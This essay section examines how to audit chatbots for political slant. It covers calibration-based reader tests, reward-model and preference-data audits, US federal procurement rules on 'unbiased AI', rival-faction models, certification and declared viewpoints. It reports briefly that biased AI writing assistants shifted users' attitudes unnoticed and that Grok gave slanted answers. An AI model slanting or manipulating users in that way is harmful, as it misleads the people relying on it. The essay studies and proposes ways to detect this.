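Asking readers whether a text seems slanted can't replace the reader test, because they may not notice the slant. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* summarises experiments in which people's attitudes moved towards the position of a biased writing assistant. Most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or ordinary version of ChatGPT. Members of both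 parties who used a biased version became more likely to lean in the direction of its bias. None of these experiments shows whether people's beliefs became less accurate, which the reader test would measure.

A small version could use 40 real policies that have published results but are unfamiliar to most readers. Before seeing any chatbot's answer, the auditor would write ten claims about each policy that the results show to be true or false, including five that would help each side if true. The tuned chatbot and its untuned checkpoint would then both answer a neutral question, such as "What happened after this law took effect?", at their usual length.

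The auditor would recruit 600 people, half from each party, and randomly assign them to three groups of 200. One group would read the tuned chatbot's answers, another the checkpoint's, and the third nothing. Each person would cover four policies and give a probability for all 40 claims. They should earn a bonus for accuracy, because Bullock and colleagues found that payment makes partisans less likely to give answers that just flatter their party. The result would be the difference between the first two groups' signed gaps. The auditor would compare both groups with the third to see whether either chatbot's answers taught people anything.

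The number of readers and policies depends on how much their results vary. Suppose the signed gaps of people in the same group have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the effect of the tuning varies between policies with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of the difference is then

√(15²/40 + 2 × 25²/200) ≈ 3.4 points.

By the convention used earlier, the test could detect a difference of about 10 points.

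| Item | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| 600 readers, at $5 for 20 minutes plus an average bonus of $2 | $4,200 |
| Recruitment fee of one-third | $1,400 |
| Preparing and checking 40 policies, at three hours each and $50 an hour | $6,000 |
| Total | $11,600 |

Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many readers and policies and would cost about $46,000. In the smaller version, adding a fourth group of 200 readers to read answers from a copy tuned to the opposite view would cost about $1,900.

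The test may also harm participants by leaving some of them with false beliefs about real policies. The auditor should show everyone the full results at the end, but this may not undo the effect. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people before or after they used the tool did not stop their attitudes from shifting. Using old or foreign policies that participants will never vote on would reduce the harm, although people may react less strongly to slanted answers about subjects they don't care about.

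Language models could replace the readers at much lower cost, so a developer could run the test after every stage of training. But a model may have already learned the facts in training, and may not draw the conclusions that a person would from an omission or a loaded word. The auditor would first need to check that the models' answers shift in the same way as the 600 people's. The questions should also stay secret, because a developer who knew them could train the chatbot to mention those ten facts about each policy and slant everything else.

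## Who could run the audit and what they would need

A newspaper with a subscription can question a chatbot, but it can't find out how the company chose its raters. The company has little reason to publish that information if it is unflattering. Outside auditors therefore depend on the access the company allows, which comes in roughly four levels.

| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
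|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the chatbot favours one side in its probabilities or its prose | Whether viewpoint tuning is the cause |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to answering differently | Whether viewpoint tuning is the cause |
| The reward model and the untuned checkpoint | What the training rewarded, and how far it moved the model | Why the reward favours one side |
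| The preference data and rater instructions | Whether the lean came from the raters, their instructions or the pretrained model | How the finished chatbot behaves |

### From the public product to the raters' instructions

An auditor can measure a signed calibration gap using only the public product, but can't explain it. Companies usually add hidden instructions to every conversation, so a slant might come from a paragraph that is easy to delete rather than from the model itself. A company can also replace the model halfway through an audit. Some measurements require many answers. If a chatbot says poverty fell in 73 of 100 answers, the estimated rate still has a standard error of about 4 points, and collecting 100 answers for each of 800 claims means collecting 80,000.

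An auditor who can see token probabilities needs far fewer queries. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next one. If the company releases these probabilities, the auditor can get the 73% directly from a single question that demands "yes" or "no". The auditor can also use them to look for knowledge that the model's stated probabilities leave out, as Hedna and colleagues did with the word "True". But if the model reasons at length first, the probability of its final word mostly reflects the reasoning it has just written, so the auditor has to sample repeatedly again.

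A reward model is in some ways easier to audit than a chatbot because it can score any text. The auditor can write a true answer and a false one, matched in length and tone. Suppose an auditor writes several hundred such pairs, with the true answer helping party A in half of them and the false answer helping it in the rest. The scores below are invented.

| Type of pair | Score of the true answer minus the false one | Share of raters predicted to choose the true answer |
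|---|---|---|
| The truth helps party A | +2.2 | 90% |
| The truth hurts party A | −0.6 | 35% |

If being true adds t points to an answer's score and helping party A adds a points, then t + a = 2.2 and t − a = −0.6. This gives t = 0.8 and a = 1.4, so helping the party raises the score from this reward model more than being true does. With no partisan reward, a would be about zero.

The auditor starts with the untuned checkpoint. If it gives the true answer 60% of the time for both types of pair, training with the penalty weight β set to 1 should raise that rate to 93% where the truth helps party A and lower it to 45% where it hurts the party. The auditor can make this forecast without training anything, then check it against the finished chatbot.

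Outsiders can seldom run the audit because they lack access to the reward model. Users never interact with it, so a company has no need to release it. A rival could use it to copy the company's tuning, and others could use it to search for bad answers that score well. Even companies that release a chatbot's weights often don't release the reward model. If the chatbot was tuned with DPO, the auditor needs both the finished model and the frozen reference copy.

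The preference data can show where the 1.4 points came from. If only party A's supporters chose the false answers, the choice of raters is the likely cause. If raters of every party chose them, the auditor should read the instructions, where the developer may have told everyone to mark down certain criticisms. If the raters mostly chose the true answers, the reward model may have inherited the lean from its pretrained base, as Christian and colleagues found with "Freedom" and "Love". The instructions are also the best evidence of the developer's intent, which matters under American federal rules.

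### What the US government requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Ideological neutrality, as quoted in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily find them.

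The only dogma in that definition is one that conservatives object to, which is an awkward start for a neutrality rule. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) left the example out when it restated the principles in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Every vendor of a language model has to supply four things:

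- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to include a measurement of political bias. An agency that wants more can ask how the developer trained the model to be factual, what hidden instructions the model follows when evidence is incomplete, and how it performs on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. But Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. A federal buyer will therefore usually get a description of the training rather than the reward model or the preference data.

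The order was still in force in late 2026, and agencies were applying it in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause requiring that a model not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause doesn't mention intent, so an unintended lean could count as a violation. Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and verify compliance every year. The department can withhold payment if a contractor fails to fix a problem.

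Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has instead dropped the ban on partisan judgements and most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" from its new clause. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October as a deviation from existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The next day, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and a reminder that they must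 comply with the White House's directives.

A calibration audit would meet some of these demands but not others.

| What the federal rules ask about | Would a calibration audit answer it? |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging uncertainty | Yes, and better than a test that only counts right answers |
| Truthful answers to factual questions | Partly, because a model can state good probabilities and still write false prose |
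| Ambiguous compared with straightforward questions | Yes, if the auditor groups the claims this way |
| Paired prompts on political topics | No, because they compare the treatment of two sides in prose |
| Intentional partisan judgements | No, because the evidence of intent is in documents such as rater instructions |

The OMB guidance doesn't set a maximum for any of these measures. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance only requires information from vendors and doesn't prohibit agencies from buying any particular model. If a vendor reported a signed gap of 20 points, the agency would have to decide whether that was too much. The two principles can also conflict when the prompts in a pair rest on premises that aren't equally true.

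Calibration audits might be most useful for meeting a less prominent requirement of the GSA clause, which gives contractors seven days to report any material change that substantially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. Contractors can't do that reliably unless they measure each version, and the comparison with an earlier checkpoint is designed for this. But many couldn't make the comparison because they resell or build on other companies' models and may have little more access than an ordinary customer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade coalition's objection that such firms can't generally guarantee a model's neutrality.

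In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier OMB memo requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI systems, but the December guidance doesn't mention it. Agencies must revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts. The government kept expanding its use of xAI's Grok even after Hickok's organisation and others warned the OMB that the chatbot was neither objective nor neutral, citing its answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and the Holocaust death toll.

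These are good reasons to want outside testing. But Hickok goes too far in arguing that language models only reflect patterns in their training text and have no way to determine what is factual. The best bots now forecast almost as well as professionals on questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

### Letting rival factions train their own models

Many conservatives distrust the companies' tests, and many progressives would distrust tests by the Trump administration. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman proposes an approach that doesn't require a tester both sides trust. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model, or adapt an existing one, to predict the world accurately. They would then use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to find what it treats as true rather than what would please its makers. If the two models agreed,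 even voters who couldn't follow the technical details would have good reason to believe them. Shulman compares this to scientists of different religions, who agree about when the dinosaurs lived although their creation stories conflict.

The proposal assumes that the two teams have data they can both learn from, accept the same answer key, and are equally able to train a good model.

Models that share data agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each of two models answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, agreement adds nothing, and the answer is right 80% of the time. If a common source determines both answers on half the questions and the errors are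 independent on the rest, an answer they agree on is right 86% of the time. The teams could estimate the overlap by checking how often both models are wrong on questions that events have since settled. That would be 4% of questions with independent errors, 12% in the mixed case and 20% with identical errors.

The teams' training data seems likely to overlap a good deal. A conservative team that used the usual training text could inherit the left-leaning imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found in it. But two teams can safely learn from the same evidence, just as scientists who agree about dinosaurs study the same fossils, provided the evidence doesn't come only through one side's account. Training on outcomes should help, because a model that has absorbed a slanted account will make worse predictions where the account is wrong.

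A shared answer key is realistic for elections and court rulings. Crime is harder, because police records and surveys of victims can move in different directions. If one team trained on police records and the other on surveys, both models could be perfectly calibrated and still disagree about whether crime had risen. The teams would have to agree on one source before training. They would also need fresh questions for the final comparison. Shulman points out that training a model on whether there was a recession in 2008 also gives it clues about unemployment and health that year, so questions about those would no longer be a fair test.

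Equal competence may be the least realistic assumption. Gab set out to build a conservative model, but its model, Arya, produced mostly left-wing arguments. Smaller groups usually adapt one of a few existing pretrained models, which increases the overlap in data. The interpretability methods also aren't ready, since the probes that Slocum and colleagues tried failed to detect the most plausible false facts.

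A faction might also prefer a model that flatters it. Shulman expects leaders will still want accurate advice, because they need policies that work and are popular. That is plausible for a party that has to win elections, but less so for a movement that mainly wants to keep its members. Shulman also accepts that most voters couldn't make sense of a model's code and weights. They would have to trust that their own side's experts had done what they claimed.

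Disagreement between the models would be useful too. If the left's model gives each event in a set a 70% chance and the right's gives each 40%, about 20 independent outcomes should usually show that at least one model is wrong. This comparison also works without training new models. People from each party could choose half of the questions, and the two groups could put them all to existing models and publish the results together. Shulman likewise wants people whom each faction trusts to take part in building or auditing these systems.

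### Certification and its capture

Most users will never audit a chatbot, and companies won't hand their reward models to strangers. An independent certifier could help with both problems. It would inspect the reward model and the rater instructions in confidence, as an accountant inspects a company's books, and publish its findings.

Barnes's optimistic scenario from 2021 already included certified assistants. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes a standard that a certifier could apply. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. A chatbot that gives a 40% probability that poverty fell, but tells users flatly that it did, would be a clear case. Evans and colleagues want institutions to evaluate systems both before and after release, which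 matters because a developer can retune a chatbot after it passes. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024), suggests surveying different groups about what would convince them that an AI system is trustworthy. Without such surveys, a certifier could assess every model correctly and still have no influence on the people who most need the information.

Whoever controls the certifier could decide what counts as true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. Even an honest certifier could do harm if it made mistakes, because developers would train their models to pass. In 2020, a certifier would probably have marked the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as false, which would have given companies that needed the certificate a reason to train their chatbots to reject it with unjustified certainty.

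The GSA clause quickly raised concerns about how officials would apply it. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for whatever officials decide to exclude. Hickok, by contrast, complains that officials aren't enforcing their own standard against Grok. Both problems arise when a body with political interests decides which models to act against. Secret tests make this worse, although they also stop developers from training on the questions. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a June draft of the clause let the government test models without disclosing its benchmarks in advance. A certifier could get most of the benefit of secrecy by publishing its rule for choosing questions before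 the test and the questions afterwards.

Both parties should also have seats on the body that runs the audit. Shulman cites the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both, because one party alone shouldn't referee a contest between two. That commission has often deadlocked, but deadlock would do less damage to an answer key, because members can report the claims they disagree on separately and score the rest. Competition between certifiers would be another safeguard, though developers might then choose the most lenient one.

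A certifier can reasonably report a model's calibration on claims that representatives of both parties accept as settled. It shouldn't certify that a model is "neutral", because that would mean ruling on values.

### Declaring the viewpoint

A developer can avoid the argument about neutrality by declaring a viewpoint and publishing the model's calibration record. A political party could state on its chatbot's front page that the chatbot supports a higher minimum wage, and list underneath how far it overstates claims that help each side. Users would know whose priorities shaped the chatbot's advice and could see whether those priorities had distorted its facts. The executive order leaves some room for this because it allows partisan judgements that users can readily find.

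The record would need to cover every released version and give the signed gap, the resolution on each side, the untuned checkpoint's results and the number of separate events behind the claims. The developer would also have to register each audit in advance, because otherwise it could run ten and publish only the best. With 100 independent claims per side, the best of ten audits would typically show a gap close to zero even if the model's true gap were 10 points.

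Magisterium AI and Arya already declare a viewpoint, but Arya's results in the *Post*'s test show that such a label can be wrong. Even an accurate label may not protect people. Warnings didn't stop biased writing assistants from shifting users' attitudes. Shulman notes that people tend to choose media that confirm their prejudices, so some users would pick a chatbot for its politics without ever looking at the record.

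Journalists and rival developers would read the published figures, and they could repeat the part of the test that needs only the public product. Disclosure is harder to capture than certification because outsiders can do this checking and nobody has to approve the model before people can use it. It also gives partisan and religious developers a way to earn trust from people who don't share their views. On factual questions about wages, a church's chatbot with a gap of 3 points would be a better source than a supposedly neutral one with a gap of 15, but users can find that out only if both developers publish their figures.
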